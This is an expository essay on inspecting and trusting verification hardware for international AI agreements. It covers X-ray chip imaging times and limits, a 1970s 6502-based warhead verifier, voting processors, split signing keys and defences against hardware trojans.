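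For several years the team could not resolve details much smaller than 15 nanometres, because the beam wobbled by about 20 nanometres and blurred long exposures, according to Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues in *High-resolution resolution X-ray tomography via burst ptychography*. The team switched to bursts of exposures lasting a few thousandths of a second each. Software worked out where the beam had been in each exposure and added together those that matched.

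X-ray imaging of a chip reached a resolution of 4 nanometres in 2024. The sample came from an AMD processor made in a 7-nanometre process, according to Flaherty in *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. It was a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide, and the team damaged the chip by cutting it out with an ion beam. Flat chips are harder to image this sharply, because the depth that stays in focus shrinks with the square of the resolution. Going from 19 to 4 nanometres cuts that depth to about a twentieth. New software increased it at least tenfold, which was enough for the thin pillar. Nobody appears to have published a 4-nanometre image of an intact chip.

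### How long a whole device would take

The team reported a speed of 14,000 resolution elements per second. An element seems to be a cube as wide as the image's resolution, judging by an earlier paper that one member of the team co-wrote. In *Coherent imaging at the diffraction limit*, Thibault, Guizar-Sicairos and Menzel (2014) imaged a region 10 micrometres wide at a resolution of 22 nanometres in 8.5 hours, and gave the speed as around 3,000 elements per second. The region contains about 94 million cubes 22 nanometres wide, which works out at 3,070 per second.

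The 2024 figures fit the same definition. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that the team collected data for 40 hours. At 14,000 elements per second, that makes two billion 4-nanometre cubes, with a total volume of about 130 cubic micrometres. A pillar 5 micrometres wide and 6.5 micrometres tall has about that volume.

A square millimetre of chip, imaged to a depth of 5 micrometres, contains 78 trillion of these cubes and would take about 180 years to scan. *SLS-2*, a description of the plan to upgrade the Swiss Light Source, projected about 40 times as many coherent X-rays. If the scan sped up by the same factor, it would take about four and a half years. At that speed, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would take about 3,500 years.

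The upgrade is now complete. *Instrumentation for high-resolution 3D imaging via X-ray ptychography at the SLS* (Holler, 2026) describes new optics for the beamline and a fast shutter to handle the extra power, but the best chip image it cites is still the one from 2024.

Accepting a blurrier image saves far more time than a brighter source. Levine, Alpert and colleagues (2023), in *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging*, note that the number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume rises with the inverse fourth power of the resolution. Doubling the size of the smallest visible detail therefore cuts the number of photons to a sixteenth. For one square millimetre, 5 micrometres deep, that gives:

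| Resolution | At the 2024 speed | With 40 times the X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nm | 180 years | 4.4 years |
| 8 nm | 11 years | 3 months |
| 16 nm | 8 months | 6 days |

These times are optimistic because they assume that the detector and motors can keep up. The 2019 scan, at 19 nanometres, would have taken about five years per square millimetre. The Bochum electron microscope took 37 hours per square millimetre, but it photographed only the gates.

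Even so, a resolution of 16 nanometres would be sharp enough for a verification chip made on a 28-nanometre process, whose narrowest wires are about 45 nanometres wide. If the times in the table hold, imaging a device of 2 square millimetres would take less than two weeks. The finest wires in a current AI chip are too narrow for this resolution, so the parties could make inspection much easier by choosing an older process for the verification chip.

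Inspectors could also keep the full 4-nanometre resolution and examine only the most sensitive circuits. Imaging an area 100 micrometres square would take nearly two years at the 2024 speed, or 16 days with the 40-fold gain. In an advanced process, an area that size would hold about a million transistors, probably enough for a signing circuit. In Hettinga's *X-Ray Upgrade Can See Transistors in 3D*, Intel engineer Baohua Niu says that with existing imaging methods "you really need to know what you're looking for ahead of time". With X-rays, inspectors have less need to know this in advance, but only if the device is small.

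Levi and Aeppli hope that better sources and optics will eventually deliver 10,000 times as many X-rays. Imaging a square millimetre at 4 nanometres would then take less than a week, but a large AI chip would still take 14 years. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that the method is too slow for large-scale inspection. They propose speeding it up by using the regular, layered structure of chips.

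### What the image shows

X-rays show metal wiring best, because copper and tungsten scatter them much more strongly than silicon and glass do. X-ray imaging would therefore fill the largest gap in the Bochum inspection, which didn't cover most of the wires. A rerouted connection or an extra wire leading to the signing key should be visible if the resolution is good enough.

A chip can contain metal that isn't in its design file for ordinary manufacturing reasons. Levine and colleagues compared their image of a 130-nanometre chip with its design file and found many extra small metal squares. The foundry had added them to keep each layer evenly filled, which makes it easier to polish flat. The circuit itself matched the file. A Verifier would need the foundry's final version of the layout as well as the designer's, and should check that none of the filler connects to anything.

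Software can also hide a difference between a chip and its layout. Levine and colleagues' program was biased toward smooth images, and it merged some vias that were separate. Levi and Aeppli want to improve their images by giving the software information about the chip's design and the design rules. This is sensible when looking for manufacturing faults, but a program biased toward the expected layout may treat a small trojan as noise. Inspectors should reconstruct the image without the layout and then compare the two.

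Doping is nearly invisible to ptychography. A 4-nanometre cube of silicon contains about 3,200 atoms, and even in the heavily doped parts of a transistor, only about six of them are likely to be dopants. Phosphorus, a common dopant, has just one more electron per atom than silicon, so it scatters X-rays almost identically. A trojan that changes only the doping would pass this inspection.

Other methods are more sensitive to dopants but are not ready for this use. X-ray fluorescence, which identifies elements by the X-rays their atoms give off, has a detection limit of hundreds of atoms (*Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy*, 2023). Xie, Bergamaschi and colleagues mapped the doping of working X-ray sensors without damaging them (*Non-destructive 3D doping imaging of silicon sensors*, 2026). But their maps have a resolution of tens of micrometres,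 about a thousand times the size of a transistor, and the method relied on the sensors' own electronics to take the measurements.

### Whether the chip still works

Levi and Aeppli call their technique non-destructive because it leaves the wiring in place, but the chip may no longer work afterwards. X-rays knock electrons loose in a transistor's insulating layers, and the charge left behind changes the voltage at which the transistor switches.

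Thibault and colleagues' image, at 22 nanometres, used 8.5 million photons per square micrometre for each of 720 views. In silicon, that is a dose of roughly 80 million grays (a gray is one joule of absorbed energy per kilogram), and a sharper image needs an even larger dose. Ordinary commercial chips tend to fail between a hundred and a few thousand grays, and Levi and Aeppli mention that heavy exposure can also deform a chip. Aidukas and colleagues are looking for ways to reduce the dose, and describe imaging chips while they run as a future possibility.

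Researchers also have to expose the silicon and usually thin it. *BeST* (2026) describes an experiment at a synchrotron in Hamburg on a commercial 40-nanometre microcontroller, which the team thinned from the back before imaging it.

A detailed scan therefore can't clear a chip that will later sign reports. Inspectors would still have to sacrifice a random sample, as they would with an electron microscope, but X-rays preserve the sample as evidence. If one side reported a suspicious wire, the other could scan the same chip again at a different facility. An electron microscope leaves only photographs of layers that no longer exist, and the accused government could dismiss them as fakes.

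A coarse scan might use a low enough dose to leave chips fit for service. By the fourth-power rule, a 500-nanometre image needs about 270,000 times fewer photons than a 22-nanometre one, which would cut the dose to around 300 grays. Some chips would probably survive that, and designers could make a verification chip more resistant to radiation. The image would be far too blurred to show an added gate, but it could reveal that someone had put a different piece of silicon into the package.

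### Whose machine to use

Synchrotrons are large, expensive facilities, usually run by governments or public institutes, but Levi is confident that access will not be a problem. In USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits with a record 4nm* (2024), he predicts that chip imaging and reverse engineering could be "offered as a service".

Rival governments would want to know who was doing the imaging. Switzerland has the most experience and is neutral, but Crypto AG, the cipher machine company secretly owned by the CIA and West German intelligence, was also based there. A dishonest operator could replace the data from an infected chip with data from a clean one. To guard against this, the parties could bring test chips with alterations known only to themselves. Each could also take a copy of the raw diffraction patterns and reconstruct the images with its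 own software.

The United States and China could also check each other's results, because both have new synchrotrons of the brightest type. *Nano-laminography with a transmission X-ray microscope* describes imaging a chip at the upgraded Advanced Photon Source near Chicago, using X-ray lenses instead of ptychography. Microscopes of this kind can resolve details of about 10 nanometres and take around an hour to image a small volume. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometres at the High Energy Photon Source near Beijing. This was for a two-dimensional image of a test pattern, so it doesn't show that the facility can already inspect a chip in three dimensions. If each government scanned chips from the same batch at its own synchrotron, neither would have to trust the other's machine, but each would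 learn the chip's complete wiring. That would be acceptable for a verification chip with a published design, but not for Nvidia's latest product.

Smaller machines would let inspectors work in a building that both sides control. Levine and colleagues note that laboratory instruments better suit the security requirements of governments and companies. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), Fonseca, Levine and colleagues at NIST adapted an electron microscope to produce X-rays by firing its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. They imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip at a resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres. The scan took just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours using their previous detector, and they calculate that two hours would have been enough for a similar image.

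The researchers first had to thin the chip to six layers of circuitry and 8.6 micrometres of silicon. They expect synchrotrons to remain faster and sharper than their own machine. But at two hours per scan, ten machines like theirs could cover a 2-square-millimetre device in about two months, if it was made with a process as old as 130 nanometres.

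## A 1970s processor in a warhead verifier and the case for small trusted devices

Every way of inspecting a chip works better on a small chip with large features, so the designers of a verification device can help inspectors by giving them less to inspect. Two nuclear arms control researchers took this idea unusually far by building a warhead inspection device around a processor from the 1970s.

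### Inspecting a warhead with an Apple IIe

A treaty that limits nuclear warheads may require inspectors to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a warhead. The object's gamma rays can help identify it, because the number of rays at each energy depends on the materials inside and how they fit together. But those numbers would also reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Researchers have therefore tried to build an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation and displays only a pass or a fail. The warhead's owner has to trust that the device leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to trust its answer. A Prover and a Verifier would need to trust a verification chip in the same ways.

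Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of work had produced no device that met both demands. They blame the complexity of the electronics and mention one earlier system that ran Windows XP. Their device consists of an Apple IIe home computer, two extra circuit cards and a standard radiation detector. The computer's processor, the MOS 6502, has 4,237 transistors and runs at about a million cycles a second.

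The inspectors first measure a warhead they trust, such as one they have picked at random from a missile, and store the result as a template. To check another warhead, the device records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes. The 6502 sorts them into 12 energy ranges and compares the count in each range, M, with the template's count, T. It adds up the differences as

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

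If the template has 10,000 rays in one range and the new measurement has 10,100, that range adds 1 to the score, which is typical of random variation. A count of 11,000 would add 100. Kütt and Glaser provisionally failed any object with a total score above 100, but they expect the parties to a treaty to negotiate the limit.

They tested the device on laboratory sources, using radioactive cobalt to represent the genuine warhead and the same cobalt with a little caesium to represent a fake. After 150 measurements of each, the scores formed two clearly separate groups. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. The experiment showed that a very primitive computer can do the job, but it did not include anyone trying to cheat.

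### Why trust a chip from the 1970s

One argument for the 6502 is that inspectors can examine all of it. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Kütt says that scientists "can literally check every transistor in the circuit". At a minute per transistor, one person would need about two working weeks. The chip is made with an 8-micrometre process, so its features are visible under an ordinary optical microscope. Enthusiasts have worked out the complete circuit from photographs, and others have built a working copy from separate transistors. Inspectors therefore have a reference design that neither government supplied.

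Testing alone would not be enough, even for a chip this simple. The registers a programmer can use hold 54 bits, which can take about 18 quadrillion values. Stepping through them at a million a second would take about 570 years.

The other argument is the chip's age. Kütt and Glaser consider it implausible that anyone making processors more than forty years ago hid a flaw that could defeat a device nobody had yet designed. Inspectors can't take apart the chip that will do the measuring, but its age gives them some reason to trust it.

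That argument applies only to chips that really are old. The American company Western Design Center still makes the 6502, and a forger could put a new chip into an old package. Kütt and Glaser suggest using an X-ray microscope to compare the chip with the known circuit, or finding a way to confirm its age directly. They are also considering storing the program and the template on punched cards, which anyone can read by eye.

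### What a small device could do in a data centre

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. Kütt and Glaser try to shrink it until people can inspect, test and mathematically verify all of it. Baker and colleagues similarly recommend that network taps and sensors be as simple as possible and that all parties use the same open design, which the parties might develop together.

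Arms control offers a precedent for inspecting small batches of special equipment. According to Sandia Lab News, an American laboratory built fewer than 24 sets of radiation detection equipment for New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia. The Russians inspected the equipment for 30 days as part of the approval process.

A 6502 would be far too slow to monitor an AI cluster. It can read at most one byte per cycle, or about a megabyte a second, whereas Baker and colleagues put the traffic between AI servers at around 100 gigabytes a second on each connection.

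But a simple device can be much faster than a 6502 if it does only one job. A circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 needs roughly 20,000 gates and can process 64 bytes in about 65 cycles. At a billion cycles a second, a hundred copies could keep up with a connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second. Together they would have about two million gates, not many more than the 1.5 million cells on the 28-nanometre chip that the Bochum team photographed. Comparing two hashes takes only about 500 more gates. The device could sign its reports with the same circuits, because some signature schemes, including one of NIST's post-quantum standards, use only hash functions.

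Such a device could prove that data had not changed since it passed a certain point. It could not work out what the data meant, so it could not count the operations in a training run or recognise a forbidden run. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor that can re-check one of a Blackwell's 192 computing units. If the number of transistors grows in proportion to computing power, that would take about a billion transistors, as many as 250,000 copies of the 6502 contain. A larger machine, such as the Verifier's own cluster, would have to analyse the data, and the small device's hashes would stop the Prover from changing it in the meantime.

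The warhead device's task is also easier in one respect, because inspectors stand next to it. A lamp that shows pass or fail is enough, and it gives a trojan almost no way to leak secrets. A chip that reports to a distant Verifier needs a signature, which has room for hidden data.

### Open designs and rearranged circuits

Petrie and Aarne list three ways to reassure both sides that a guarantee processor has no backdoor. Its makers could publish the design and let inspectors scan randomly chosen chips, they could use reprogrammable chips, or they could have processors from different manufacturers vote.

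Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an article from a blockchain research company, explains that designers can't publish a chip's layout without the foundry's permission, because the layout contains the foundry's confidential data. Foundries had allowed this only for old processes, the most advanced at 130 nanometres. Making the same chip at 130 nanometres instead of 28 can cost 20 times as much, and the result is 5 to 10 times worse in speed or power use. Governments could avoid this problem by having the foundry show the layout to both sides' inspectors without publishing it.

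*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists six things that users of today's secure chips take on trust. Scanning a chip against an open design addresses two of them: that the design is secure and that the factory followed it. Users must still take the other four on trust. These concern secrets, such as that no one kept a copy of the chip's key.

Flashbots points out that if the factory generates the key and loads it into the chip, it can keep a copy, and even a perfect scan of the chip will not reveal this. The chip should therefore generate its own key after delivery. It could also derive a key from tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits that nobody can control or copy. Probing these circuits should change them and destroy the key, although Bellemare says researchers need to study the limits of this protection.

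Reprogrammable chips, or FPGAs, make it harder for a foundry to know where to put a trojan. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of mostly identical blocks, which its owner configures later. Petrie and Aarne expect the regular grid to be easier to check for irregularities. They also suggest using many configurations that do the same job in different ways, so that the foundry can't know which blocks will matter.

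Suppose the count of operations could be stored in any of 1,000 places, and the parties choose one at random for each device after delivery. A trojan that corrupts one fixed place would affect the count in about 100 of every 100,000 devices. That wouldn't hide a large training run, but it might be enough for an attacker who needs only one compromised device.

Some parts of an FPGA, including the test port and the circuit that loads the configuration, stay in the same place however the chip is configured, so an attacker would probably target them. The ProASIC3's hidden access, for example, was through its test port. An FPGA also needs many more transistors than a fixed circuit that does the same job, so inspectors have more to check.

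### Three processors that vote

Petrie and Aarne's third proposal is a majority vote among processors from three manufacturers. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* traces the idea of using redundancy against hardware backdoors to a 1988 thesis.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the Prover has compromised any one processor, independently of the others, and that compromised processors all give the same false answer. The Prover can falsify a report if it controls at least two of the three, which has a probability of

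3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote therefore cuts the risk from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. But this changes if two of the processors contain the same bought-in circuit block and their 10 percent risk comes from that block. A Prover who has compromised the block controls two votes and can outvote the honest processor. The risk is then 10 percent again, the same as with a single processor.

Buyers may not know what their suppliers share. One of the universal keys for Fudan's access cards also opened some old cards from NXP and Infineon, which are supposed to be separate manufacturers. Processors with different brand names may also be made in the same foundry or designed with the same software. Wahby, Howald and colleagues warn in *Verifiable ASICs* (2016) that comparing chips from two foundries gives no assurance if the foundries collude. They consider collusion a real possibility because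 there are so few advanced foundries.

Two backdoored processors can give the same wrong answer without communicating, because the same pattern in the data can trigger both backdoors. Backdoors from two attackers who haven't coordinated are less dangerous, because they would probably activate at different times or give different wrong answers, and the mismatch would expose them.

A stricter rule would accept a report only if all three processors agree. This makes false reports much less likely, but one compromised processor can then block every report:

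| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can falsify reports | Chance that the attacker can block reports |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent processors, two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Three independent processors, all must agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Two share a block, two must agree | 10% | 10% |
| Two share a block, all must agree | 1% | 19% |

The stricter rule seems better for reports of compliance, because a false report may go unnoticed, while everyone notices a missing one and can investigate. The same rule would be bad for a device that can shut down the AI chip, because a single manufacturer could then stop the Prover's work.

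Under the stricter rule, two processors might be enough if each side made one. A false report of compliance would have to come from the Verifier's own processor as well, and a false accusation from the Prover's. The parties would not have to rely on a third manufacturer being neutral, as Crypto AG's customers mistakenly did.

Some component also has to compare the answers, and an attacker who controls it controls the result. But this component can be very simple. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* notes that engineers can formally check monitors made of only a few gates. The parties could even build the comparison circuit from separate parts large enough to see.

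Voting does not keep the Prover's data secret. Every processor reads the data, so a spy needs to compromise only one of them and find a way to send the data out.

### Splitting the signing key

If each of three processors holds a copy of the signing key, the attacker has three chances to steal it. *A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) describes Myst, a device that avoids this by never putting the whole key in one place. Myst has 120 smart-card chips that work in groups, and each chip in a group creates its own share of the key.

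Three chips can together produce the signature from the earlier example, z = k + h × x, in which the key x was 23, the nonce k was 58 and h was 7:

| | Key share | Nonce share | Part of the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 + 7 × 5 = 55 |
| Chip 2 | 8 | 18 | 18 + 7 × 8 = 74 |
| Chip 3 | 10 | 20 | 20 + 7 × 10 = 90 |
| Total | 23 | 58 | 219 |

An attacker who controls two of the chips still doesn't know the third chip's share, so the key is safe as long as one chip is uncompromised. When the chips create the key, each must commit to its contribution before it receives the others', or a compromised last chip could set its share to cancel theirs out.

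If each of n chips has an independent probability p of being compromised, the chance that the key is safe is

1 − p<sup>n</sup>

If each chip has a 10 percent risk of being compromised, the chance that all of them are is one in a thousand with three chips and one in ten billion with ten. Signing took about half a second whether a group had one chip or ten. But as with voting, the benefit depends on the chips' risks being independent. Mavroudis and colleagues say that if one company designs all the chips, the device protects only against dishonest foundries.

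When every chip has to take part in signing, any one of them can block a signature by not responding. Other schemes need only some of the chips. If any three of five can sign, the group still works when two do not respond, but three compromised chips can together recover the key. Mavroudis and colleagues chose to require every chip because one that does not respond is easier to find and replace than one that leaks secrets unnoticed.

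In an AI agreement, each side could supply some of the chips, so that neither could forge a report by stealing the key shares from its own chips. The chips would still sign a false report if they accepted it as genuine. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that malware on an authorised computer could use Myst to sign documents. Each side's chips would therefore need to check the measurements before signing, or receive them from a source that both sides trusted.

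### A slow chip that checks a fast one

Voting is inefficient for large calculations because every processor has to do all the work. Wahby and colleagues have a fast, untrusted chip do the calculation while a slower, trusted chip checks it. The trusted chip could come from an old domestic factory or be an existing processor made before trojans became a concern, like Kütt and Glaser's 6502.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in AI, and a well-known method can check a result with much less computation than it takes to produce it. Suppose the fast chip multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and reports the result as C. The trusted chip then picks a random column of numbers, r, and calculates A × (B × r) and C × r. The two answers match if C is correct and almost certainly differ if it is wrong, because the fast chip had to report C before r was picked. For tables with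 10,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a trillion small multiplications and the check takes 300 million.

Wahby and colleagues use a more general method for calculations with many layers of additions and multiplications. The trusted chip sends random challenges about each layer, working back from the output to the input, which it already has, and checks that the fast chip's responses are consistent throughout. For 20 layers of about 33,000 operations each, using 61-bit numbers, a wrong result has less than a one in a quadrillion chance of passing. This holds regardless of how the fast chip behaves or how powerful it is.

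The drawback is that the fast chip must also produce a proof, which in earlier systems took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Wahby and colleagues reduced this extra work, but by their estimates the method beats a trusted chip working alone only if the fast chip's manufacturing process is more than a decade ahead and the calculation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. Even then, it was only about two to three times better. Their version also needs someone to deliver a hard drive of prepared data to the trusted chip from time to time.

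The method is an imperfect fit for AI calculations because it needs exact arithmetic, whereas AI chips round their results. A checker that tolerates rounding errors may also accept small deliberate changes. More importantly, the method could only help a Verifier confirm a declared calculation. A correct answer doesn't show that the fast chip kept its data secret or did no undeclared work.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

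Formal verification covers every possible input, so it can rule out a rare trigger that testing could miss. Kütt and Glaser's program is only about 2,000 instructions long, so formally verifying all of it would be realistic.

Larger systems are harder, but Dalrymple (2025) argues in *flexHEG*, a talk on hardware for AI agreements, that they are possible. Dalrymple cites HACMS, a US military research project that ran from 2013 to 2017, as evidence that engineers can build software with no exploitable bugs. Extending such software to new uses, for example by adding and verifying drivers for Nvidia's chips, would take a lot of skilled work.

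Baker and colleagues also describe formal verification as labour-intensive, but wrote in 2025 that AI might make it cheaper. AI can now write long, computer-checked proofs of research mathematics, so labour should be much less of an obstacle. The parties wouldn't have to trust the AI, because a small program can check every step of a proof, and each side can write its own checker.

People still have to write the specification, and a bad one can let a backdoor through. If it requires only that the device output the correct hash, the device can meet it while also sending the signing key through another pin. The specification has to forbid every output except the agreed report. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* observed that nobody had a formal model of hardware backdoors, so defenders couldn't state precisely what their methods ruled out. Stating that precisely is easier for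 a device with one input, one output and one job.

A proof about a design also doesn't show what the foundry made, and an ordinary proof doesn't cover leaks through power use or radio emissions. Dalrymple thinks securing hardware against electromagnetic and physical attacks is less clearly possible than securing software.

### Keeping the trigger away

As Baker and colleagues note, a Verifier that operates its own device can help keep a trojan dormant by holding the temperature and voltage steady, deciding when the device runs and preventing anyone else from touching it. A trojan that needs an unusual physical condition may then never activate.

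The Prover still supplies the data, which could contain a trigger. The scrambling method in *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* is simplest for parts that only store or move data, because a trusted circuit can scramble the data with any random number on the way in and unscramble it on the way out. If the trigger is a sequence, the article suggests reordering the inputs or inserting dummy inputs between them. If a trojan needed 50 memory requests in a certain order, a random shuffle of those requests would have about a 1 in 3 × 10<sup>64</sup> chance of producing it. A Verifier checking stored records could shuffle them freely, since the result for one record doesn't depend on the others.

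The article's prototype microcontroller used these and similar defences, which added less than 8 percent more silicon. They protected every part except the adder, so the designers included two adders and compared their results. Shuffling does not help if one record contains the whole trigger, and the Verifier would then have to rely on comparing devices from different suppliers.

### Old parts, slow devices and the sensor

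The supply of chips made in the 1980s cannot grow. This might not matter for warhead inspections, since New START needed fewer than 24 sets of equipment. But an AI agreement that put one device beside each of 100,000 AI chips would need at least 100,000 working parts, plus more for inspectors to destroy. Western Design Center estimates that manufacturers may have made ten billion 6502s, but that includes recent ones, and old electronics wear out. A new chip with a simple design could replace them and would be as easy to inspect, but inspectors could no longer rely on its age as a reason to trust it.

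A slow device can still catch sustained cheating by examining a random sample. If it checked one record a second and one record in a thousand was false, it would find about 86 false records a day, but it would probably miss a single forbidden message. A faster circuit also has to pick out the sample and hold it until the slow device is ready. A Prover that controls that circuit can keep every false record out of the sample.

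The warhead device has a similar weakness. The 6502 gets its radiation readings from a modern detector through a converter chip, and a commercial module supplies the detector with high voltage. Kütt and Glaser say that separate, visible components could replace the module. But if someone altered the converter to send the readings of a genuine warhead, the 6502 would calculate correctly from false numbers and pass a fake. A tap on an optical cable would likewise depend on the receiver that turns light into electrical signals, and a fast receiver contains a complicated chip.

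Kütt and Glaser's device includes a partial check on its sensor. Welding rods containing thorium surround the detector and emit gamma rays of a known energy, which the software uses to calibrate every measurement. A Verifier could similarly send known data through a network tap at random times and check the hashes. This would expose a receiver that was faulty or always falsified data, but a trojan in the receiver could pass the test data on correctly until its trigger arrived. The parties would therefore have to inspect the receiver as carefully as the device behind it, and guard the cable from the receiver to the device.
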